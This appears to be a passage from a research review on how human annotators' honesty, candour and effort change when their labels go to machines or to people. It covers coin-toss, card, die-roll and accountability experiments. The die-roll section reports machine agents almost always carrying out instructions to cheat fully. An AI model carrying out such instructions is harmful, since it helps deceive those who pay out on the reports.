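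Such an experiment would need a lot of workers. Chandler and Kapelner's standard errors imply that, with around 800 people per group, they had a good chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if it was at least four to six percentage points. Reliably detecting a two-point drop caused by having a machine as the recipient would take roughly four to nine times as many people. A drop that small could still matter to a developer who buys millions of labels.

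### Telling employees that their work trains AI

No published trial appears to have varied only whether workers were told their labels would train an AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) instead varied the task design, incentives and quality of AI suggestions for 2,784 participants extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) varied whether people expected an AI or a human to grade their picture captions, but not what the captions were for.

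The closest study measured people's willingness to supply data rather than the quality of what they supplied. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 full-time US employees one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that companies can train such systems on recordings of their employees. Employees who saw that video were more reluctant to document their work, demonstrate their skills on camera or accept more monitoring. They scored 35% higher on an index of this reluctance than the other group.

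Those answers were about hypothetical requests, but Cullen and colleagues also made a real one. The participants earned extra money by answering surveys online, and the researchers asked to use their responses to develop an AI that could answer surveys in their place. Most people in both groups agreed. The employees who had learned how companies use work data were about 3% less likely to agree, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also wanted $13 (25%) more to take part in a 100-minute session that would train the AI further. When the question included a reminder that the researchers might use someone cheaper, the gap shrank to $4. Neither gap was statistically significant.

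Both groups knew when they made these choices that their responses would train an AI, so the comparison shows the effect of a fuller explanation rather than the effect of knowing. The explanation was also not neutral, because it described employers learning to copy their workers' skills. An equally detailed video about patients who benefit from AI might have made people more willing to share.

People who refuse the work leave the developer with less data, and from a different set of people, but unlike careless workers they don't add bad labels. Those who object most to training AI may never apply for annotation work, so an experiment on working annotators could find that the purpose makes little difference because the people it would have bothered are missing. Chandler and Kapelner's workers learned the purpose after accepting the job but before starting it, so the researchers could count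 those who then left. A trial that tests the effect of telling workers their labels will train AI would need to do the same.

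## Experiments on honesty and candour towards machines

Annotators can lie about having done a task even when they know what it is for, and much of their work involves claims that nobody else can easily verify, such as that a fact-check took 40 minutes or that one joke seemed funnier than another. Economists and psychologists have compared what people tell machines with what they tell other people. In most of these studies, people lied more for money when they reported to a machine, but they also seemed more willing to admit embarrassing things to one. Both effects probably occur because no one is there to think badly of them.

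### Ten coin tosses at home

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 people from a pool of student volunteers in Zurich. In the first, 468 of them tossed a coin ten times at home and wrote down the results. A table showed whether heads or tails would win on each toss. They earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every win they reported, and nobody else could see the coin.

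One group of participants reported their results to an experimenter in a Skype voice call without video, and a second group typed them to an experimenter in a Skype chat. A third group filled in an online form, and a fourth called an automated system that asked for the results in the experimenters' recorded voices. The experimenters knew every participant's name and promised not to ask questions about the results.

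Eight wins out of ten could be luck, so the researchers could not identify individual liars. They could, however, estimate how much a whole group lied. Let p be the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, and m the share of losing tosses that its members misreport. Half of all tosses win anyway, so

p = 0.5 + 0.5m, which gives m = 2p − 1

A group that reports 60% wins has therefore misreported about 20% of its losing tosses, assuming that nobody reports a win as a loss.

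| Who or what took the report | Year | People | Wins reported | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter, by voice | 2013 | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Experimenter, by chat | 2013 | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 2013 | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Experimenter, by voice | 2014 | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Recorded voice | 2014 | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 2014 | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

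Over both years, people misreported 7.6% of their losing tosses when they called a person and 23.4% when they used the form, about three times as many. This ratio is less certain than the gap between the two rates, because a small error in the callers' low rate would change the ratio a lot. The gap was almost the same size in both years, and the reported standard error puts it between 9 and 23 percentage points.

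Giving the machine a recorded human voice had no detectable effect on how much people lied compared with the form (p = 0.90). A recording from 2014 is a poor stand-in for a modern chatbot, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Biener and Waeber in which people were also more honest with a person than with a chatbot.

Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference between reports by telephone and by computer. They object that those studies changed both the medium and the presence of a person at once. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the studies found no difference, because Maréchal and colleagues' own comparison of calls with forms also changed both.

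### Keeping lies believable

If people worry about looking dishonest, we would expect them mainly to avoid reports that look suspicious. An honest person has a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more tosses. Of the participants who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look more plausible, were about equally common in both groups and more common than chance would produce, so people who spoke to an experimenter also cheated, but modestly.

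In a separate survey, Maréchal and colleagues asked 156 people to imagine taking part. The respondents expected to care much less (by about 1.5 standard deviations) about the experimenter's opinion if they reported to the recorded voice. Fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation for the main result. If it had been important, cautious people should have cheated less than bold ones, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

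Concern for appearances can also lead people to underreport their wins. Someone who won nine tosses might tell the experimenter seven to avoid seeming like a cheat. This could explain some of the callers' apparent honesty, but not much of it. Even if everyone who really won eight or more had reported seven, the average would have fallen by less than one percentage point, while the gap between callers and form users was about eight points.

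The result is harder to apply to annotation because the experiment varied who was present when people reported, not who would later use the reports. Participants who used the form cheated even though they had good reason to think a person would see their results later, since the experimenters had greeted them, knew their names and arranged their payments.

Annotators usually enter their work on a web page, whether an editor or an algorithm will use it, so in that respect they all resemble the people who filled in the form. Telling them that a person will read their feedback next month might therefore make little difference to their honesty.

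The second experiment tested whether cheats prefer to report to a machine. The researchers asked 380 new participants to report ten tosses on a form, then let them choose whether to report another ten on the form or in a call. About half chose each. For every additional win people had claimed the first time, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form, so someone who had claimed nine wins was about 15 points more likely to choose it than someone who had claimed five.

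Luck in coin tosses shouldn't affect how people feel about using the telephone, so the pattern suggests that people who cheat try to avoid talking to anyone while doing it. Jobs without human contact could attract more of them. If annotators turned out to be less honest than, say, people who review manuscripts for an editor they know, this self-selection could be part of the reason, even if the machine audience had no effect on anyone.

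### When a machine can catch the liar

Nobody could catch a liar in the coin-tossing experiment, whereas annotators know that their employers check at least some of their work. Protte and Mir Djawadi added the risk of punishment. They asked 170 students at Paderborn University to draw a card numbered from 1 to 6 and report the number privately. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported. The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards were twos. By counting the cards left over, the researchers could tell that every report above two was a lie.

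Before paying the winner, either an experimenter or a computer ran two lotteries. A report of r led to a check with probability r/10. If the check revealed a lower number, a, the liar was still safe unless a second draw went against them, which happened with probability (r − a)/r. The overall risk depended only on the size of the lie:

P(punishment) = r/10 × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10

A punished liar received €7.50 times the true number. A winner with a two could tell the truth and receive €30. Claiming a six would give them a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, for an average of €60. On average, this winner would earn more by lying than by telling the truth, and would earn the most by claiming a six.

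Some students read these rules in advance. Others learned only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the winner's card and whether to reduce the prize. The odds were the same for everyone.

| Who ran the checks | Rules | People | Honest | Smaller lie | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Explained | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Explained | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
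| Person | Hidden | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | Hidden | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Whether a person or a machine ran the checks made no visible difference when the rules were explained. But when the rules were hidden, nearly half of the students facing a machine claimed a six, compared with about a fifth of those facing a person (p ≈ 0.01 in a simple test on these counts). The evidence for a difference in how many students lied at all is weaker (p ≈ 0.1). With around 40 students per group, even the difference in claimed sixes needs replication.

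The students don't seem to have been counting on the machine to miss things, since more than 80% in every group thought that people were more error-prone than machines. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that when the rules are hidden, concern about a human checker's opinion may explain the difference, but when people know the odds, they treat the decision as a gamble, whether a person or a machine runs it. The comparison probably understates the effect of removing people altogether, because an experimenter still looked at the winner's card in the machine condition.

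Annotators are most like the students who faced a machine with hidden rules, because they know that software logs their time and scores some of their answers, but usually not how. This evidence suggests that a company could discourage the most blatant lies by explaining its checks. That might not reduce the number of liars, though, and liars would also learn from a detailed explanation which lies would go undetected.

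The journal version, *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025), also cites a tax experiment by LaMothe and Bobek, in which people were more willing to misreport to software than to a human professional, apparently because they felt less of a social presence.

The presence of some machines does seem to reduce cheating. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite studies by Petisca and colleagues (2022), who used a robot, and Mol and colleagues (2020), who used a digital avatar. People cheated less in front of a machine that appeared aware of the situation than when alone, even though the machine could not intervene. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which a robot monitor reduced cheating about as much as a human one.

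These results are compatible with the coin-tossing experiment, in which the recorded voice asked for ten results and did not react to unusual ones, such as nine wins. A robot that reacts to what people do may feel more like a witness. An annotation website could imitate this by displaying a message that someone had judged two long answers in four seconds. A reward model trained on the label months later can't react while the annotator is working, so just knowing about it is unlikely to have the same effect.

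### Choosing dishonest training data

In the cheating experiment closest to AI training, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people could teach a machine to lie for them. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Ten honest reports would earn about 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

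In the first experiment, with 597 people, some reported the die rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". Another group chose a set of examples to train the machine. The third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The people who trained the machine chose from three sets of examples. In one set the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were always six, and in the third they were sometimes higher than the rolls. Participants could therefore teach the machine to lie without writing down any false numbers themselves.

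About 95% of those who reported for themselves were completely honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data, and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the half who used it behaved in much the same way.

About half of the trainers chose data that would make a machine lie, although only one in twenty people lied when they had to do it themselves. This looks quite different from the bargaining experiments, in which people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair, but the setups also differed. Köbis and colleagues' machine was going to act for the trainer straight away, and the trainer earned more by teaching it to lie. A player who accepts low offers teaches an AI to exploit other players, while a false die roll costs only the researchers, and only a few cents. Participants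 may also have taken the inclusion of a dishonest data set among the options as permission to choose it.

The people who reported for themselves were also unusually honest. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi, between 40% and 70% of people are fully honest in most comparable experiments. Köbis and colleagues could match each report to the actual roll, so participants who suspected this had a reason to report honestly. But the researchers could see just as easily which data set people chose, and half of the trainers still chose a dishonest one.

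Köbis and colleagues tested whether the machine itself or the vague way of instructing it had made people dishonest. They asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, both for a machine and for another person. The writers described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people (p = 0.12). But when the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, while the machines nearly always complied.

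A later experiment used a tax return instead of a die, with the tax going to charity. *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked other people to. Together, the experiments suggest that people's dishonesty depends more on whether they have to spell out the lie than on whether a machine tells it for them.

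Annotators rarely earn more by giving a false label, but they can save time by giving a careless one. Someone who compares two cover letters never has to state that they read both. If people find unspoken dishonesty easier, skimming the letters or telling a chatbot to finish the job should bother them less than ticking a box that says "I checked every claim".

### Telling a computer what one wouldn't tell a person

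In the experiments described so far, people were mostly less honest when no other person was involved. Medical patients may be more open with a computer, because they sometimes hide heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts from a doctor for fear of being judged.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested candour towards machines using a virtual interviewer on a screen, which nodded, smiled and asked people how well they slept or what they were most proud of. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told some that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them and was choosing its questions. Regardless of what people were told, a hidden operator controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

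This design comes closer than the coin-tossing one to isolating the effect of what people believe about their audience, because two participants could have had the same interview while believing different things about who was listening. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than the others (an average score of 16.5 compared with 18.6, p = 0.03). They also tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 compared with 59.8, p = 0.05). Whether an operator was really there had no detectable effect on either measure.

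The differences are modest. The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgement, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, and the figure for impression management is similar. The researchers also excluded dozens of people who did not name the kind of operator they had been told about when asked afterwards. This makes it more likely that the remaining 154 believed what they were told, but it weakens the random assignment, since people who doubted the computer may differ from those who doubted the colleague.

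Gratch and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. A journal article by the same team, which appears to describe the same experiment, found that people spoke more openly when they thought only a computer was listening, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas told USC Today that what someone will admit in person always differs from what they will admit anonymously.

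Surveys provide much more data. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites a review of seven studies in which people typically reported illegal drug use 1.3 times as often when they filled in a questionnaire themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions.

Gnambs and Kaspar's own analysis combined 460 results from studies with a total of 125,672 participants. It compared questionnaires that people filled in themselves on a computer with those they filled in on paper. People admitted more socially undesirable behaviour on the computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they took the survey individually rather than in a group. Researchers usually treat more admissions as more accurate, because people tend to under-report such behaviour. For example, some surveys have put smoking rates up to 9 percentage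 points below the rates that biological tests imply.

A later challenge came from *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, which combined studies of personality, psychological symptoms and the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. Across three meta-analyses, the overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires was 0.01, practically nothing.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Admitting to drug use is riskier than admitting to being untidy, so privacy should matter more for questions about drugs. The near-zero result comes from comparing paper forms with web pages, and people can fill in either without an observer in front of them. It therefore counts against the idea that computers themselves make people more honest, but not against the idea that people hold back in front of an observer.

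The benefit may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which people who talked repeatedly to a virtual human began to give more flattering answers, while those who used a text system gave less flattering ones. Much of this work is more than ten years old, and computers may have felt more private then. People who have read about contractors reviewing ChatGPT conversations have less reason to assume that only a machine will see what they type.

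### Trying to impress an AI

People sometimes still try to make an impression when their audience is a machine, but it may be a different one. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found in 2025 that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI, rather than a person, is assessing them.

One likely reason is that people expect an AI to value analysis. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated how decision-makers choose, on a scale from 1 for feeling to 9 for reason. The average rating was 8.35 for an AI and 4.33 for a typical person. In a later experiment, other participants played a single round of the ultimatum game, so they had no chance to teach their opponent anything. Those who thought their opponent was an AI played more like someone who cared only about money, and their belief that AI is rational statistically accounted for much of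 the change. Earlier experiments found almost no difference between the offers people would accept from AIs and from humans, so the effect on bargaining remains uncertain.

If people present themselves differently to machines, the effect would matter most when companies choose annotators. Someone interviewed for a job by an AI, as Katya was, might emphasise their logical side and say little about their instincts. A company hiring people to judge whether a chatbot sounds kind could then learn little from the interview about the instincts the job requires.

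The same habit could affect written feedback. An annotator who thinks that machines understand only reasons might explain that a cover letter contradicts itself, but not mention that it sounds cold. If many annotators did this, their comments would make people seem to care more about logic and less about tone than they do. But this is a guess, because Goergen and colleagues studied an AI that judges people, not one that learns from them.

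### Padded hours and crude jokes

The results on cheating and on disclosure make sense together if people weigh up three things when they decide what to report:

appeal of a report = what it earns − discomfort of lying − embarrassment of being seen to give it

People lose most of their embarrassment when no one is observing them. Whether this makes them more honest depends on whether lying or telling the truth would have embarrassed them more.

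Suppose an annotator has worked for four hours and considers claiming five. The extra hour would earn $20. They would pay $15 to avoid the discomfort of lying, and another $10 to avoid making a suspicious claim in front of a supervisor. Lying to the supervisor is therefore worth 20 − 15 − 10 = −$5, so they tell the truth. On a web form, the $10 no longer applies and the lie is worth $5, so they lie.

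Now suppose the same annotator has to say which of two jokes is funnier, and prefers the crude one. The pay is the same either way. Lying about a joke causes only $5 of discomfort, but admitting the preference in front of the supervisor would cause $10 of embarrassment. So they lie to the supervisor and tell the truth on the form. The amounts are invented, but the person's character need not differ between the two cases.

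Claims about hours worked resemble the coin-toss reports because a lie earns money and is hard to disprove. The same is true of claims to have checked a fact, read a long conversation to the end or practised as a nurse. If annotators feel less observed because they think only a machine will receive their work, they are most likely to falsify these kinds of claims.

Giving an opinion on a sensitive answer is more like taking part in the health interviews. An annotator may find a sexual story well written, agree with an unpopular political argument or feel comforted by a reply that a colleague would call sentimental. They may also be embarrassed to admit that they didn't understand an answer. Annotators might report all of these reactions more accurately to a machine.

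An annotator making an ordinary choice between two cover letters has nothing to gain by naming the wrong one and nothing to hide. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect annotators to lie about such preferences, and more reason to worry that they may not have read the letters.

More candid feedback isn't always more useful. Someone might enjoy a reply that calls their business plan brilliant, but choose a more critical one if they know a reviewer will see their choice. A developer trying to make a chatbot less flattering might find the critical choice more useful.

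All of this depends on whether annotators feel that someone is watching. In the health interviews, the imagined colleague was listening live, as was the experimenter on the phone. Annotators are more often unsure whether anyone will look at their work, but a large experiment with ChatGPT suggests that uncertainty may be enough to preserve people's usual behaviour. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that 74% of people trusted a partner with money when the partner made their own decisions, but only 62% did when ChatGPT decided for the partner. When people didn't know which was deciding, they behaved much as they did with a human. The experiment measured trust and cooperation, not honesty, but annotators who think a person might read their work could react similarly.

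A reviewer who sees everything could therefore improve one part of a task and damage another. Companies could avoid some of the damage by having a named person check the hours and ask for the sources behind each fact-check, while the annotator's opinions went into the data anonymously. The annotators would have to know about this arrangement and believe it, because people in the health interviews responded to what they believed about the listener, whether or not anyone was there.

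## Studies of accountability and of being observed

An audience can affect how hard annotators think as well as how honestly they report. Psychologists have studied the effects of an audience since the 1890s, first with people who worked with others present and later with people who had to defend their judgements. An audience improves work less often than one might expect. It helps with easy tasks, and it can help with hard ones if people expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. Knowing that a machine will learn from a label doesn't tell annotators whether they will have this kind of audience, because a person may check the label first.

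### Company while working

In 1898, the psychologist Norman Triplett found that people performed a task better when competing with someone than when alone, according to Vaughan, Grady and colleagues in *Social Facilitation*. Later studies found that the presence of others could also make people perform worse. The usual explanation comes from Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1965 that the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most readily. Seitchik (2016) explains that this response is probably right on simple or well-practised tasks and probably wrong on complex or unfamiliar ones.

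Zajonc and two colleagues supported the theory with an experiment on cockroaches. When other cockroaches were watching, the insects ran faster down a straight track but more slowly through a maze. Vaughan and colleagues describe a 2020 replication that did not fully reproduce that result.

There is much more evidence from humans. In 1983, Charles Bond and Linda Titus combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. Being around others made people faster and slightly more accurate at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. The gain in accuracy on simple tasks might disappear if enough null results went unpublished.

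The effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others explained 0.3% to 3% of the variation in performance, or a difference of about 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations between people with and without company. *Moving in the presence of others*, a later review of physical tasks, covered 82 studies and 7,008 participants. It found that company generally helped with tasks that depended on fitness, such as strength or endurance, but had mixed effects on tasks that required coordination under pressure.

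If the same pattern holds for annotation, being watched might speed up an annotator who marks swear words and slow down one who compares two legal arguments. Developers now pay experts mainly for the harder kind of work, so software that logs every second of their time may do more harm than it would have done to simple labelling. In most of these experiments, however, the observer was in the room. A reviewer who reads the work a week later is less distracting but has more time to find fault with it.

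### Effort that nobody can trace

People also try less hard when they pool their work. For *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. When they thought one other person was shouting with them, they reached 82% of the intensity they managed alone, and when they thought five others were, they reached 74%. They were actually shouting alone both times, so poor coordination can't explain the drop.

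Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when working collectively. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of it in 1993 and found that effort fell by 0.44 standard deviations on average. People loafed much less when someone could evaluate each person's contribution. They also loafed less if the task seemed meaningful or if they expected their colleagues to do badly, and the effect was smaller among women and in East Asian countries.

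Social loafing differs from the loss of responsibility that Klockmann and colleagues studied, in which people knew that their choices counted for less in the training data. Each student's shout added fully to the noise, but students could shout less loudly without being identified.

An annotation platform can store every label with the annotator's account number, which makes it possible to trace a misjudged pair of cover letters to the person who labeled it, although nobody could identify that person from the finished chatbot. Whether this prevents loafing probably depends on whether annotators think anyone will check. On some projects, several people label the same pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, which gives annotators an extra reason to skim if they trust the others to read carefully.

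Making workers visible to one another can improve their work. In *Don't Hide in the Crowd!* (2013), Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu paired up online workers and paid them for their own results, for the pair's combined results, or for beating their partner. Workers who also shared details such as their name and nationality with their partner performed significantly better. Sharing these details seemed to offset loafing by making workers with a joint reward feel accountable to each other, and it seemed to give competing workers more reason to win.

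The partner in that experiment was a fellow worker, not an employer or the eventual user of the work. If a fellow worker's name is enough to raise effort, annotators may not need to know that a person will read their work. But developers would struggle to copy the method on projects where contracts and code names keep workers apart, and showing a partner's nationality could provoke prejudice as well as raise effort.

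### When having to explain helps

Annotators can be observed without having to explain their choices. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on people who expected to justify their judgements in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that this expectation makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and judge how people reached their conclusion rather than which conclusion they reached.

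The reasons are mostly intuitive. People who know what the audience wants to hear can simply say it, while those who have already committed to an answer will look for ways to defend it. People may also resent an audience that has no legitimate reason to ask, or dismiss one that knows less than they do.

An earlier experiment tested the conditions about timing and unknown views. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on racial quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They told one group that the answers would be untraceable and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, while others expected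 the person to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on seven-point scales, and others wrote them afterward. Trained coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric would score 1, while someone who thought certain crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person would score 3.

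| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to answer to | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know wrote the most complex thoughts. On the position scale, where higher scores are more liberal, those who expected a liberal scored 0.69 points higher than the group with nobody to answer to, and those who expected a conservative scored 0.43 points lower.

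People who had already marked their position didn't clearly shift it towards their audience's views. But those who had to justify themselves had simpler thoughts than those who didn't, apparently because they were collecting arguments for the position they had taken.

Like annotators, the people with nobody to answer to expected their work to go to strangers who would never reply. They had heard that these strangers were human researchers, yet those who wrote their thoughts first did so in simpler terms than people who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. This suggests that a human recipient isn't enough to make people think carefully, and that much of what a human audience adds comes from expecting to answer its questions.

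The experiment is a limited guide to annotation. Even the most thoughtful group scored 2.05, well below the score for seeing two sides of an issue, so its members were often one-sided. More complex thoughts about the death penalty also aren't necessarily more accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountable people relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. Both effects would help an annotator who has just read a persuasive letter A and still has to read letter B.

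Accountable participants also reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 compared with 3.11 on a seven-point scale) but having more fun (3.93 compared with 3.15, also out of seven). Asking annotators to explain their work might therefore make the job both more stressful and more enjoyable.

### A reviewer whose tastes everyone knows

Suppose 100 annotators compare a formal cover letter with a friendly one. If nobody checks their choices, 40 would choose the formal letter and 60 the friendly one. Now suppose a reviewer checks their choices, and all the annotators have seen this reviewer praise formal writing. If half of those who prefer the friendly letter choose the formal one to be safe, the formal letter is chosen by 70 annotators instead of 40.

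In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two letters' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares of annotators who chose each one. Without the reviewer, the formal letter would have scored 0.41 below the friendly one (ln(40/60) = −0.41), but with the reviewer it scores 0.85 above (ln(70/30) = 0.85). The reward model has learned the reviewer's taste, and the chatbot will learn to write letters that most annotators like less.

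Checks for carelessness would miss this systematic shift, and extra labels wouldn't correct it if they came from people with the same reviewer.

The time annotators spend could also mislead the developer. Tetlock and colleagues found conformity only among people who had first written down their thoughts, although they had expected people to conform because it saves effort. Those who conformed seem to have worked through their audience's point of view and partly adopted it. An annotator who spends four minutes imagining the reviewer's objections looks as diligent on a time log as one who spends four minutes on the letters.

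If annotators don't know what the reviewer likes, they can't simply switch to an answer the reviewer will approve of. Their best preparation is to read the letters and look for reasons that would satisfy anyone.

Studies of people who rate or advise others for a living suggest that accountability can make their feedback worse. Hall (2015), in a review of accountability research, lists flawed performance evaluations among the harmful effects of accountability and cites a 1990 study by Klimoski and Inks. Raters in that study who expected to discuss their ratings with an employee moved them towards the employee's own assessment. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with professionals from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

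If a developer wants every invented qualification marked as a serious fault, annotators should conform, and they should know that the reviewer will enforce the rule. But telling annotators what the reviewer wants does damage when the developer is trying to learn which letter people like. A project that needs both kinds of judgment could publish its rules on facts and safety while keeping reviewers from discussing their own taste in prose.

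The order of the questions may also matter. Annotation forms can ask for a choice first and an explanation afterwards, which puts annotators in the same situation as the participants who marked their position before writing down their thoughts. Asking for the strengths and weaknesses of both letters before the choice might produce more thinking and less self-defence. A developer could test this cheaply by giving each version of the form to half of its annotators.

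### Mixed results from raters

In an experiment reported in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students watched a videotaped workplace simulation and rated how well the employees did their jobs. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than those who did not.

Research on hiring is less consistent. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* notes that in many studies, people made more accurate and less biased decisions when they expected to explain them. But in two studies by Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter, accountable raters showed more bias about candidates' age than unaccountable ones. Raters may prefer the decision that seems easiest to defend, such as choosing a young applicant if they think their employer favours young applicants.

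Thinking harder can also lead people to use information they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people held accountable for their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. An annotator who expects to defend a choice between two cover letters might mention the font or the applicant's interest in sailing, because a long list of reasons looks thorough.

Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement and choice, and that those that do require careful design. He also stressed that for accountability to work, people need to respect the audience and feel free to depart from what they have said before.

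Later research supports that caution. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly reduce self-serving bias in people's moral judgements, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the outcome. The article also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied widely. The effect depended, for example, on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they rated, and on whether they had to justify the rating or merely sign it. Another meta-analysis found that accountability alone was not a powerful motivator, and that its effect depended on how complex the task was.

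These findings don't contradict Lerner and Tetlock, who expected the effect to vary. But a theory with so many conditions is hard to refute, because researchers can usually explain a disappointing result by pointing to a condition the experiment didn't meet. The theory would be more convincing if someone listed the conditions on a real annotation project, used them to predict whether a review would help, and then tested the prediction.

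The condition about reasoning and outcomes is especially hard to apply to preference labels. To judge an annotator by outcomes, a company would have to compare each label with a correct answer, and usually there isn't one. In practice it might compare the label with the reviewer's own choice, which rewards agreeing with the reviewer. Judging the reasoning would mean checking whether the annotator read both letters, noticed the invented year of management experience and can explain the choice. A reviewer could approve of the explanation and still prefer the other letter.

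*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging people on their reasoning, but also points out blind spots in this research. On a large project, annotators' explanations are likely to become routine. After a hundred comparisons, an annotator may paste in a stock sentence about clarity and tone that fits any pair of letters, without having read either.

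### Incentives and feedback for online workers

Employers on online labour markets can't interview every worker about every answer, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes for online workers who answered questions about the content of a web page. Most of the schemes had only weak effects on quality.

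Two schemes worked clearly better. In both, workers were asked to think about how others would respond, and their pay depended on those responses. Workers in one of them were told they would be paid less if they disagreed with the others. That makes sense if the question has a right answer, because careful people will tend to agree on it.

If the same scheme were applied to preferences, it would erase minority views. An annotator might prefer the formal letter but think that 60% of the others will choose the friendly one. If pay depends on agreement, that annotator can expect to earn more by choosing the friendly letter. If everyone reasons this way, the labels will unanimously favor the friendly letter, even though 40% of people prefer the formal one. A reviewer with known tastes can cause the same conformity, but here the annotators defer to one another.

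The other scheme used the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Workers give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. The part of the score that rewards an opinion is

score = ln(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

Suppose 40% of annotators choose the formal letter, but the annotators predicted, on average, that only 25% would. Everyone who chose it scores ln(40/25) = 0.47. Those who chose the friendly letter score ln(60/75) = −0.22, despite being the majority. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected. According to the theory, people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction for it to be too low, so each person does best by reporting their view honestly.

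This makes the method more promising for preference labels than a penalty for disagreement, since it doesn't require a right answer or punish unusual tastes. But Shaw and colleagues tested it on questions with right answers. Few workers can have used logarithms to work out whether honesty would earn them more, so the method may have helped because predicting other people's responses made them reread the page.

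Incentives also can't make up for knowledge that workers lack. Performance depended a lot on the task's difficulty, and workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every scheme, possibly because some were less familiar with the kind of website they had to describe.

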